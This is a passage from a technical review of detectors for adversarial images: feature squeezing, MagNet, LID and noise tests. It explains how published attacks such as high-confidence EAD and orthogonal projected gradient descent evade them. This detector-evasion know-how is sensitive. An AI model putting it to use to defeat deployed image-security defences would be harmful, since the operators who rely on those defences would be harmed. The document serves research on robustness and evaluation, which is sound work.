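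Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the averages of two classes are 10 apart. The boundary is halfway between them, 5 standard deviations from each average, and fewer than one clean image in a million lies that far out. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest class average would easily catch an attack that stops at the boundary, but would miss one that moves the image all the way to the average of the wrong class.

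Now suppose the averages are only 2 standard deviations apart. The boundary is then 1 standard deviation from each. About a third of clean images lie at least that far from their own average, so an image that stops at the boundary looks ordinary.

The Carlini-Wagner results of Lu and colleagues resemble the first case. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are easy to tell apart, the LID detector did best at κ = 0 and lost 16 points by κ = 20. On MNIST, the AUC fell from 89.2% at κ = 0 to 77.8% at κ = 30. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a more extreme result, in which high-confidence images made without regard for the detector reduced the accuracy of a model protected by LID to 2%, although no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, or about 4 of the 255 steps.

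Adversarial images near the boundary and those far beyond it also seem to differ from clean images in different ways. When Lu and colleagues trained one detector on Carlini-Wagner images from all five κ values, AUC at κ = 0 fell from 99.1% to 84.2%, even though the detector had five times as many adversarial training examples.

Clean images are often close to a decision boundary too. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the L2 distance to the nearest boundary and found an average of 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) counts how many steps an attack needs to push an image into a randomly chosen class. Natural images needed very few, and by this count alone ordinary adversarial images were indistinguishable from them. Only images that an attacker had made resistant to random noise stood out, because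 they lay deeper inside the wrong class. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distance also varies greatly between images. This variation further widens the overlap between natural and adversarial images.

*Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (2024) uses boundary distance as a statistic for radio-spectrum data and includes DeepFool among the ways to estimate it. For images, *Persistent Classification* (2024) suggests that sampling many points around an input is likely to work better than using only its distance to the boundary.

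Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to the image and records how the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other logit changes. Noise tends to push an adversarial image back towards its true class, while for a natural image the changes have no particular direction. This difference can distinguish two images even when they are the same distance from a boundary. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99% of PGD images with a false positive rate below 1%.

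It is also uncertain how close the images in the 2023 comparison were to the boundary. The aeroplane classified as a "bird" with 91% confidence shows that not all of Wang and colleagues' DeepFool images barely crossed the boundary, but one image can't show what was typical. If the classifier was that confident about most of them, nearness to the boundary could not explain why detectors missed them. Researchers could check this by plotting a histogram of the classifier's confidence in its wrong labels, using the images they already have.

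### Why CIFAR-100 gives the worst results

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 results to the classifier's lower accuracy and less informative feature maps. Their layer experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. A detector that received only the raw image, and so used no feature maps, still dropped from an AUC of 95.0% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 to 79.7% on CIFAR-100. The perturbations must have been harder to detect in the pixels, most likely because they were smaller.

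One would expect smaller perturbations with more classes. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, and a CIFAR-100 image has 99. Suppose each wrong class independently has a 1% chance of lying within some short distance of the image. The chance that at least one does is then 9% for CIFAR-10 and 63% for CIFAR-100. Real classes are not independent, since an image close to "oak" is probably also close to "maple", so the true difference is likely to be smaller.

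The attacks' success rates support the same conclusion. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, FGSM changed the label of 79% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. JSMA's success rate rose from 70% to 86%, and EAD's from 48% to 89%. Cohen and colleagues also attribute these increases to the number of classes.

Low classifier accuracy also makes detection harder. Clean images that the classifier mislabels lie on the wrong side of a boundary, and many correctly labelled ones must lie close to one. When the averages in the two-class example are 2 apart, the classifier mislabels 16% of clean images, and a detector would have to distinguish these from adversarial images. Cohen and colleagues discarded the mislabelled images, but the correctly labelled ones close to the boundary remained.

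Class count and accuracy do not determine the result on their own, however. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC against EAD is 24 points higher with Wang and colleagues' Inception-V3 classifier than with their ResNet-34, although both have the same 100 classes and Inception-V3 is slightly less accurate (73.0% against 75.3%). Some networks apparently arrange the same classes in a way that suits this statistic much better.

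### An experiment that would separate the causes

In published comparisons, several properties of the adversarial images vary at once. FGSM and DeepFool images differ in distortion, distance past the decision boundary, the shape of the perturbation and sometimes the choice of wrong class. To separate the effects of these properties, researchers would have to use the same clean images and classifier and change one property at a time.

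EAD is convenient for testing how a perturbation's shape affects detection, because β controls how sparse the perturbation is and β = 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. A researcher could run EAD at several values of β, with one wrong class fixed for each image, and then scale every perturbation until the wrong class's logit leads by the same amount. Any remaining difference in AUC would come from the perturbation's L2 distortion or its shape. Comparing only images with nearly equal L2 distortion would then isolate the effect of shape.

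Shrinking each FGSM perturbation until it barely changes the label would show how much of the attack's detectability comes from using a larger ε than necessary. Enlarging DeepFool perturbations to the usual L2 size of FGSM perturbations would test Krakover and colleagues' explanation. If it is right, DeepFool's edge-like changes should still be harder to detect than FGSM's noise-like changes of the same size.

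CIFAR-100 could be used to test the effect of class count, because it has a second set of labels that sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. Training the same network once on each set would change the number of classes but not the photographs. Stopping the 20-group training early, when the network reaches the accuracy it achieves on the 100 classes, would also hold accuracy roughly constant. Lu and colleagues came closest to such a design by varying κ and β with untargeted attacks, but they used only one kind of detector, did not match the images for distortion and did not include CIFAR-100.

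## Detectors that compare an image with a cleaned copy, and high-confidence EAD

A detector can clean an image and check whether the classifier's prediction changes, rather than measure how unusual the image looks. A slight blur rarely stops a network from recognising a cat, but it can undo a faint perturbation. If an image has barely crossed the decision boundary, a small change can move it back, so the small perturbation that makes a DeepFool image hard to detect from feature statistics may make it easy to detect this way.

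The four-pixel classifier from earlier can illustrate this. It labels an image A if 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 3.3 is positive and B if negative. Suppose a detector rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and flags the image if the label changes.

| Image | Pixels | Score | Pixels after rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 |
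| DeepFool | 0.694, 0.398, 0.398, 0.398 | −0.024 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.3 |
| EAD | 0.59, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3 |

Only the DeepFool image returns to class A. Three of its four changes are smaller than half a rounding step, so rounding removes them. The EAD image is almost as close to the boundary, but its single change is too large to round away. (With rounding levels in other places, the results could differ.)

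### Noise reduction and feature squeezing

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, adjusted the amount of cleaning to each image. Their detector first computes the image's entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness *i*. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8. Below 4, the detector reduces the image to two brightness levels, and between 4 and 5 to four. Above 5, it uses six levels and also computes a smoothed version, which averages each pixel with 12 others in a cross around it. For each pixel, it keeps whichever of the two values is closer to the original. A handwritten digit survives coarse rounding and a photograph doesn't, but attacks on digits also need larger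 perturbations, so the coarser cleaning is necessary there.

Liang and colleagues tuned these settings on FGSM images only. The table shows how the detector did on ImageNet photographs with the classifier GoogLeNet.

| Attack | Caught | Correct label restored | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | 89.6% | 76.5% | 9.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 78.9% | 59.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepFool | 94.5% | 90.0% | 6.9% |

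Doubling ε makes FGSM harder for this detector to catch, whereas it usually makes it easier for detectors that use feature statistics. Liang and colleagues report that their filter restored the right label for 95% of the 1,625 DeepFool examples the detector caught on two networks, or 91% of all 1,696 examples.

Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, compares class probabilities instead of labels. The detector makes several simplified ("squeezed") copies of the image and runs the original and each copy through the classifier. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It then uses the highest score. For MNIST, one copy is pure black and white, and another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window. For CIFAR-10, one copy has 32 levels per colour, one uses the same median filter,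 and one averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in the training half of their data exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 for MNIST, where squeezing hardly changes the classifier's output, but 1.1402 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that the detector caught, with each attack's average L2 distortion. Each detection rate is based on only about 50 images.

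| Attack | L2 distortion | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 20.8% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 0.37 | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, next class | 0.29 | 100% |
| JSMA, next class | 4.95 | 83.7% |

FGSM is the hardest attack to catch here, which nearly reverses the usual order. Xu and colleagues call the result surprising and suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations explain it, since their squeezers suit small ones. Size can't be the whole reason, because JSMA has by far the largest L2 distortion yet is easier to catch than FGSM. JSMA's changes resemble isolated black and white specks, which median filters remove well.

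The high CIFAR-10 threshold also gives some advantage to attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. Suppose only two classes matter, and squeezing lowers the wrong class's probability from 55% to 20%. The label changes back, so Liang and colleagues' detector would flag the image. But the feature-squeezing score is only 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, below the threshold of 1.14. The score can exceed that threshold only if the wrong class loses more than 57 percentage points. The classifier's average confidence in its wrong labels was 73% for DeepFool and 98% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. This may be why the detector caught every Carlini-Wagner image but missed almost a quarter of the DeepFool ones.

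### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder as the cleaner, which is a network that tries to reproduce its input image. They trained it only on clean images, so it should reproduce those well and adversarial images less accurately. MagNet flags an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. The CIFAR-10 version also compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and its reconstruction.

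For the second comparison, MagNet divides the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before applying softmax. Suppose the wrong class leads by 20 logits and reconstruction halves the lead. Without the division, the wrong class's probability is above 99.99% both before and after reconstruction. With a temperature of 10, it falls from 88% to 73%, a change the detector can detect.

If none of these tests flags the image, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original, a step Meng and Chen call the reformer. They count an attack as stopped if MagNet either flags the image or labels it correctly after reconstruction. By this measure, MagNet stopped 93.4% of images from the L-infinity version of DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.9% of FGSM images. Without MagNet, the classifier labeled only 4.5% of those DeepFool images correctly. The reformer probably accounts for much of the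 improvement. When Xu and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors without the reformer, on their own classifier and attacks, the detectors caught only about half of the successful CIFAR-10 attacks.

### What happens when attack confidence rises

The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD push an image further past the boundary when the attacker raises the confidence setting κ. Suppose the correct class originally leads by *g* logits. An attack that puts the wrong class κ ahead has shifted the gap by *g* + κ. If cleaning removes a share *r* of that shift, the correct class wins again only if

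*r*(*g* + κ) > κ

At κ = 0, any cleaning restores the correct label. If *g* is 5 and cleaning removes 60% of the shift, it restores the label up to κ = 7.5. Above that, the cleaned copy keeps the wrong label. Real cleaning doesn't remove a fixed share, but the experiments show the same effect.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images, using the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues. They used β = 0.01 for EAD on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The attacks did not take the detector into account. The table gives the share of untargeted attacks that succeeded despite the detector.

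| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner | EAD | Average L2 distortion of EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

Higher confidence requires larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 50 quadruples EAD's L2 distortion, to nearly that of FGSM at 8/255. Sharma and Chen still describe the visual distortion as minimal, though they find it more noticeable when the attack targets a specific class. Targeted attacks also need a higher κ. When the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability, EAD at κ = 30 succeeded on only 23% of CIFAR-10 images.

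In Sharma and Chen's tests, EAD has a higher success rate than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST at low κ. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks are level from κ = 30 upwards, though EAD's L1 distortion is lower. The success rates therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that EAD outperforms Carlini-Wagner in all cases. EAD's higher success rate on MNIST is probably due to the black-and-white squeezer, which rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes a change to a black pixel of less than half the brightness range, but a larger change can turn the pixel white. At κ = 20, EAD's largest change to a pixel averages 92% of the range, compared with 67% for Carlini-Wagner.

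Even a simple attack can get past the squeezers if its perturbation is large enough. FGSM repeated for ten iterations succeeded on all 100 CIFAR-10 images at an average L-infinity distortion of 0.07, or about 18 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On MNIST it needed a distortion of 0.9, which visibly spoils the digit.

### MagNet's weak range

MagNet should be less vulnerable to a high κ, because it also measures how far the image is from its reconstruction. Meng and Chen found that its reformer restores the label at low κ and fails at high κ, where the reconstruction error is large enough to detect. MagNet did worse at intermediate κ, where the perturbation is too large to repair and too small to detect, but it still stopped more than 80% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at every κ they tried.

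The dip is much deeper for EAD. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), Lu, Chen and colleagues ran EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended classifier, then tested the resulting images on the same classifier protected by MagNet. At the best κ for each attack, 90% of EAD images succeeded on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% of Carlini-Wagner images. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), but they had trained their own copy of the defence to attack, whereas EAD needed no knowledge of the defence.

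The 2018 figures may make MagNet look weaker than it was, because Lu and colleagues trained their own version and couldn't reproduce the original results. The gap between the two attacks is better evidence, since both were tested against the same defence. Smaller perturbations don't explain that gap, at least by L2, because EAD's most successful images on MNIST had an average L2 distortion of 2.80, against 1.48 for Carlini-Wagner. Lu and colleagues credit the L1 term, which leaves unimportant pixels unchanged, but they don't show why this should fool an autoencoder.

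They also tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding two tests that compare probabilities cut EAD's best success rate on MNIST from 90% to 56%. Giving the autoencoder's layers 256 filters instead of three helped against Carlini-Wagner but made EAD more successful, raising its best success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 94%. Perhaps a more accurate autoencoder also reproduces more of EAD's perturbation.

Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, added a detector that estimates the mutual information between the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. With this detector, the share of EAD images stopped rose by up to 32 percentage points on MNIST, but by no more than 3 on CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues suspect the detector's image generator was not good enough for photographs.

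### LID and high-confidence images

Pairing a cleaning detector, to catch images near the boundary, with one based on feature statistics, to catch those far beyond it, may not cover both cases. The LID detector of Lu and colleagues, which uses feature statistics, also got worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack as κ rose, and its results for EAD followed no clear trend.

The table shows the share of untargeted EAD images on CIFAR-10 that each of the three defences stopped. The figures come from Sharma and Chen for feature squeezing, Hsu and colleagues for MagNet, and Lu and colleagues for LID. The MagNet figures count repaired images as stopped.

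| κ | Feature squeezing | MagNet | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 70.7% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 54% | 26.4% | 60.4% |
| 20 | not tested | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| 30 | 22% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| 40 | not tested | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| 50 | 6% | 60.0% | not tested |
| 70 | 0% | 81.5% | not tested |

Small differences between columns are not reliable, because the studies used different classifiers and Sharma and Chen's β was a hundredth of the value in the other two. The trends within each column are more reliable. Feature squeezing gets steadily worse as κ rises, MagNet is worst around κ = 10 to 20, and LID never stops much more than half of the attacks.

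Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on a different network and tested whether they fooled the original classifier and escaped its LID detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0, but few needed catching because the classifier labelled 96% of them correctly. A higher κ makes images more likely to fool a second network. At κ = 40, 31% of the EAD images fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, and 19% also escaped the detector. On MNIST, 98% fooled the classifier, and 68% also escaped the detector. Raising κ helps an attacker who has no access to the classifier, even though it enlarges the perturbation.

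### Would a joint detector close the gap?

A rough calculation from the table suggests that combining MagNet and LID would help but still miss many EAD images. If the two made independent mistakes on the same system, together they would stop about 83% of EAD images at κ = 0 and 61% at κ = 20. Even if they never caught the same image, they would stop at most 26.8% + 46.9%, or about 74%, at κ = 20. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because the LID detector had trained on the same attack at the same κ. When Lu and colleagues trained it on a mixture of κ values, it caught only about 43% of EAD images at every setting. A joint detector would also combine the false alarms of both.

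Not knowing which κ works best is only a small obstacle for an oblivious attacker. Any high value works against feature squeezing. Against MagNet, the attacker has to choose a value in the range where the defense is weak, which is about 10 to 30 for EAD on CIFAR-10.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, a conference poster, extends feature squeezing by comparing the hidden layers' outputs as well as the final probabilities, and reports a significant improvement in detection. This could help detect an image that keeps its wrong label after squeezing, if squeezing still changes the earlier layers' outputs. Yun and colleagues' detector checks whether successive layers agree and needs no cleaned copy, but their standard tests don't include EAD.

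### Recent methods and diffusion models

Researchers continue to develop detectors that alter the image and check how the prediction changes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a mask across CIFAR-10 images and found that the classifier's confidence varied much more for adversarial images made with nine attacks than for the originals. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds random noise to medical scans and compares the predictions before and after. *AEGIS* (2026) criticises most such detectors for relying on a few measures of instability, and adds checks on whether the image's content makes sense.

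Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a more powerful way to clean an image. The defender adds random noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise to produce a natural-looking picture. The amount of noise matters for the same reason as the number of brightness levels in Liang and colleagues' filter. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that existing methods damage the image's content too much.

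High-confidence EAD makes this trade-off harder. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, the best possible test separates a noisy adversarial image from its noisy original by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖₂ is the perturbation's L2 size. On CIFAR-10, that size was 0.24 for DeepFool in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 1.55 for EAD at κ = 50 in Sharma and Chen's. To hide the EAD perturbation equally well, the defender would need about 6.5 times as much noise. A diffusion model may need less, because it can restore the right label without removing every trace of the perturbation.

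*FlowPure* (2025) uses one model for both cleaning and detection. The model learns which way and how far to move an image to clean it, and the size of the first movement is the detection score. The paper calls its detection results preliminary and compares them only with BEYOND, the detector that checks an image against altered copies of itself.

A defender who combines cleaning with detection must also run the steps in the right order. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied a different task, recognising AI-generated pictures by the small errors left when a model reconstructs them. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model first was largely ineffective as a defence because it removed the errors the detector needed. A detector of adversarial images that relies on reconstruction error could have the same problem, so it should receive the original image as well as the cleaned one. No study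 from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this kind of joint detector against EAD at a range of κ values.

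## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits of detection

DeepFool and EAD evade some detectors even though they weren't designed to. An attacker who knows which detector is in place can evade it deliberately, and since 2017 researchers have attacked detectors this way to find out how much protection they add. Usually, one group publishes a detector that measures some property of adversarial images, such as an unusually low density of neighbours, and tests it on existing attacks whose images have that property. Another group then makes images that fool the classifier but lack the property.

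*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) proposes an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust. The cycle of defences and attacks can therefore continue indefinitely. The table gives a short history.

| Year | Detectors | Attacks and outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Principal components of hidden layers | FGSM (2014), JSMA and DeepFool (2015), Carlini-Wagner (2016) |
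| 2017 | Extra class, second classifier, kernel density, feature squeezing, MagNet | EAD; informed attacks on ten detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet |
| 2018 | LID, Mahalanobis distance | High-confidence EAD against LID, MagNet and feature squeezing |
| 2019 | Noise test on logits, NNIF | Informed attack on the noise test |
| 2020–2021 | – | Informed attacks on thirteen defences, then on four detectors; Tramèr's theorem |
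| 2023 | Wang and colleagues' detector | – |
| 2024–2026 | Detectors that their designers train or test against informed attackers | – |

Some attacks that evade a detector already existed when the detector was tested. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack were public in 2017, when Grosse, Gong and their colleagues tested their detectors on FGSM and JSMA.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. They attacked each one with their L2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong class, and considered oblivious, limited-knowledge and adaptive attackers. Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed, even against the oblivious attacker. The table compares results on older attacks with results on the Carlini-Wagner attack for five of the detectors, with false positive rates in brackets.

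| Detector | Older attacks | Carlini-Wagner, oblivious attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class; second classifier | Nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA | MNIST: 98.5% and 98%; CIFAR-10: 70% (40%) |
| Network attached to a hidden layer | 99% of FGSM and JSMA | CIFAR-10: 81% (28%) |
| Principal components of hidden layers, first stage | 80% (0%) on ImageNet | MNIST: 62% (37%); CIFAR-10: 56% (40%) |
| Dropout uncertainty | 96% of FGSM and JSMA on MNIST (under 1%) | MNIST: 75%; CIFAR-10: 95% |

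The third detector has several stages and accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, so the stages' false alarms add up. The complete detector flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Grosse and colleagues' statistical test for batches of images also failed. It detected no significant difference between clean digits and 100 digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, or between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images when given all 10,000 test images.

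Kernel density worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the clean images they came from, so the detector would rate them as more normal than the originals.

One detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from most to least variable. Adversarial digits had unusually large values on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, which is almost always black in MNIST because the digits are centered. The last 74 components mainly describe those border pixels, which a typical attack changes slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border unchanged.

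A related defence classified images using only their first few principal components, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the rest. Keeping 25 components nearly tripled the distortion an attack needed, compared with the same small network using all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool and more accurate.

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers not to rely on FGSM and JSMA alone, since most detectors that catch those two fail against stronger attacks. They point out that FGSM was designed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks rather than to produce high-quality adversarial examples.

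### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An informed attacker adds the detector to the quantity that the attack minimises. For the kernel density detector, this became

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · (classifier penalty + detector penalty)

The first penalty falls to its minimum once the classifier gives the image the wrong label, and the second reaches zero once the detector accepts the image. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves both.

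The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows why this can require very little extra distortion. Suppose that in clean images the first pixel is usually about 0.5 brighter than the average of the other three, and that a detector flags any image where this gap is below 0.4. DeepFool, without its overshoot, produces (0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which the detector catches because the gap is 0.3. An informed attacker can instead use (0.75, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35), which also lies exactly on the decision boundary but has a gap of 0.4. The L2 distortion rises from 0.346 to 0.361, about 4%. A real image has thousands of pixel values, so an attacker usually has many ways to change the label without disturbing a particular statistic.

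The table gives the average L2 distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed with and without each detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network attached to a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

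Against the first two detectors, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image with 10% and 13% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. The kernel density and dropout detectors made the MNIST perturbations large enough for people to start noticing. Blurring the image before classification, another of the ten methods, removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of the defense. It did not help against an attacker who treated the blur as one more layer of the network.

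Dropout was the hardest of the ten detectors to defeat, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner consider not completely broken. It still caught 60% of the images from their first informed attack. They found that the attack failed because the uncertainty score varies too widely in size for any constant *c* to balance it against the distortion. They replaced the score with the goal of making many copies of the network, each with random units dropped, agree on the wrong label. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes remained invisible.

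An attack may fail because it was poorly designed, not because the detector is strong. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector catches most informed attacks.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

Wang and colleagues call the informed attacker "relatively rare" and give a compromised server and a rogue employee as examples of how someone might gain access to the detector. An attacker may not need that access. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and tested whether images made to evade one would also evade the other. When both were extra-class detectors, 98% of the images evaded the second, with an average distortion of 5.3. The attack also succeeded 98% of the time on an unprotected network, with an average distortion of 5.1.

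Of the images made to evade one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector, 84% also evaded the other copy. Raising the attack confidence increased this to 98% but also increased distortion by 28%. To evade the kernel density detector, the attacker needed only the 5% of the training data that the defender hadn't used.

None of these attackers saw the detector's output, so the secrecy that Wang and colleagues rely on would not have stopped them. Also hiding what kind of detector was in use might help.

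### Combining weak detectors

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether detectors that each only slightly increase the distortion an attacker needs might increase it a lot when combined. It combined Gong and colleagues' second classifier, Metzen and colleagues' hidden-layer network and the kernel density detector, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distortion needed to fool the classifier and all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone, and both distortions are invisible.

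Many images made to evade one detector also evaded others. Of the images made to evade only the hidden-layer network, 51% also evaded the second classifier and 92% evaded kernel density. Images made to evade kernel density evaded the other two detectors only about a fifth of the time.

Feature squeezing is itself a combination because it compares the original image with several simplified copies. He et al. attacked a version with two copies, one reduced to eight levels per colour and the other smoothed by a median filter.

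| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Average L2 distortion needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.214 |
| Median filter only | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels only | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 0.601 |

Every attack succeeded, and the adversarial images had a lower average suspicion score than the clean ones, 0.168 against 0.225. The full detector was easier to evade than colour reduction alone, yet an image that passes the full detector will usually keep its wrong label when the number of colour levels is reduced. The distortion of 0.945 found for colour reduction alone was therefore probably not the smallest possible. That attack may have searched less efficiently because rounding colours leaves no useful gradient to follow.

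On MNIST, the combined detector raised the distortion from 1.38 to 4.76. A third defence, which checks whether specialist classifiers trained on subsets of the digits agree with a general one, raised it by only 6%.

### The noise test, and retraining in rounds

Roth and colleagues (2019) detect adversarial images by measuring how the logits shift under random noise. They suggested that an attacker who knows about the test would make images that keep their wrong label when noise is added. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tried this in *Are Odds Really Odd?* and found that the test still caught almost half of the images.

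They then made adversarial images that imitated clean ones. For each class, they recorded the average logits of clean images, with and without noise, and matched the adversarial images' logits to those averages. They changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. They also tested a small neural network that used the same logits as the noise test, and retrained it on their own attacks. The table gives the share of images caught on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate.

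| Detector | Ordinary attack | Noise-resistant attack | Imitated logits | Attack on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Network on the same logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | – |
| Network trained on imitations | – | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

For the last row, Hosseini and colleagues repeatedly attacked the detector and retrained it on the results. This taught it to recognise earlier attacks but did not make the next one harder. After 25 rounds, it caught 83.1% of the imitations but only 2.9% of images from a new attack on the final version. Its false positive rate was 5%, so it flagged clean images more often than images from the new attack.

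The result applies to detectors that use only logits. An attacker has to imitate more when the detector uses more of the network, though the 2017 results suggest this may not be enough to stop the attack.

### When designers test their own defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested against attackers who knew the defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, including some detectors, although most had survived such attacks by their own designers. Twelve of the design teams confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply.

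Many of the original attacks failed because they optimised the wrong objective. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and its designers tried to fool all the detectors at once. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so Tramèr and colleagues targeted that one, trying each wrong class in turn. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

The review also covers the noise test and the similar detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. That detector assumes that an adversarial image can't both keep its label under noise and lie as close to a decision boundary as natural images do. Tramèr and colleagues made images that do both. They first produced a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it back towards the original until it was close enough to the boundary. Accuracy fell below 1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the detector flagged none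 of the images.

To pass the noise test, they made the adversarial image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, much as Hosseini's group had done with class averages. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged over the detector's random noise. Ordinary attacks had failed because Carlini-Wagner images were less resistant to noise than clean images, and PGD images were more resistant.

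Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate such tests, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors.

A joint objective needs a weight for the detector. If the weight is too low, the detector catches the image, and if it is too high, the label doesn't change. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that needs no such weight. It improves one goal at a time, using only the part of the gradient that leaves the other goal unaffected. In the four-pixel example, this means lowering every pixel by the same amount, which keeps the brightness gap at 0.5. Lowering each pixel by 0.2 reaches the decision boundary with an L2 distortion of 0.40, slightly more than the best joint solution. The method reduced four published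 detectors to 0% accuracy and a 0% detection rate.

### The evidence for NNIF and the 2023 detector

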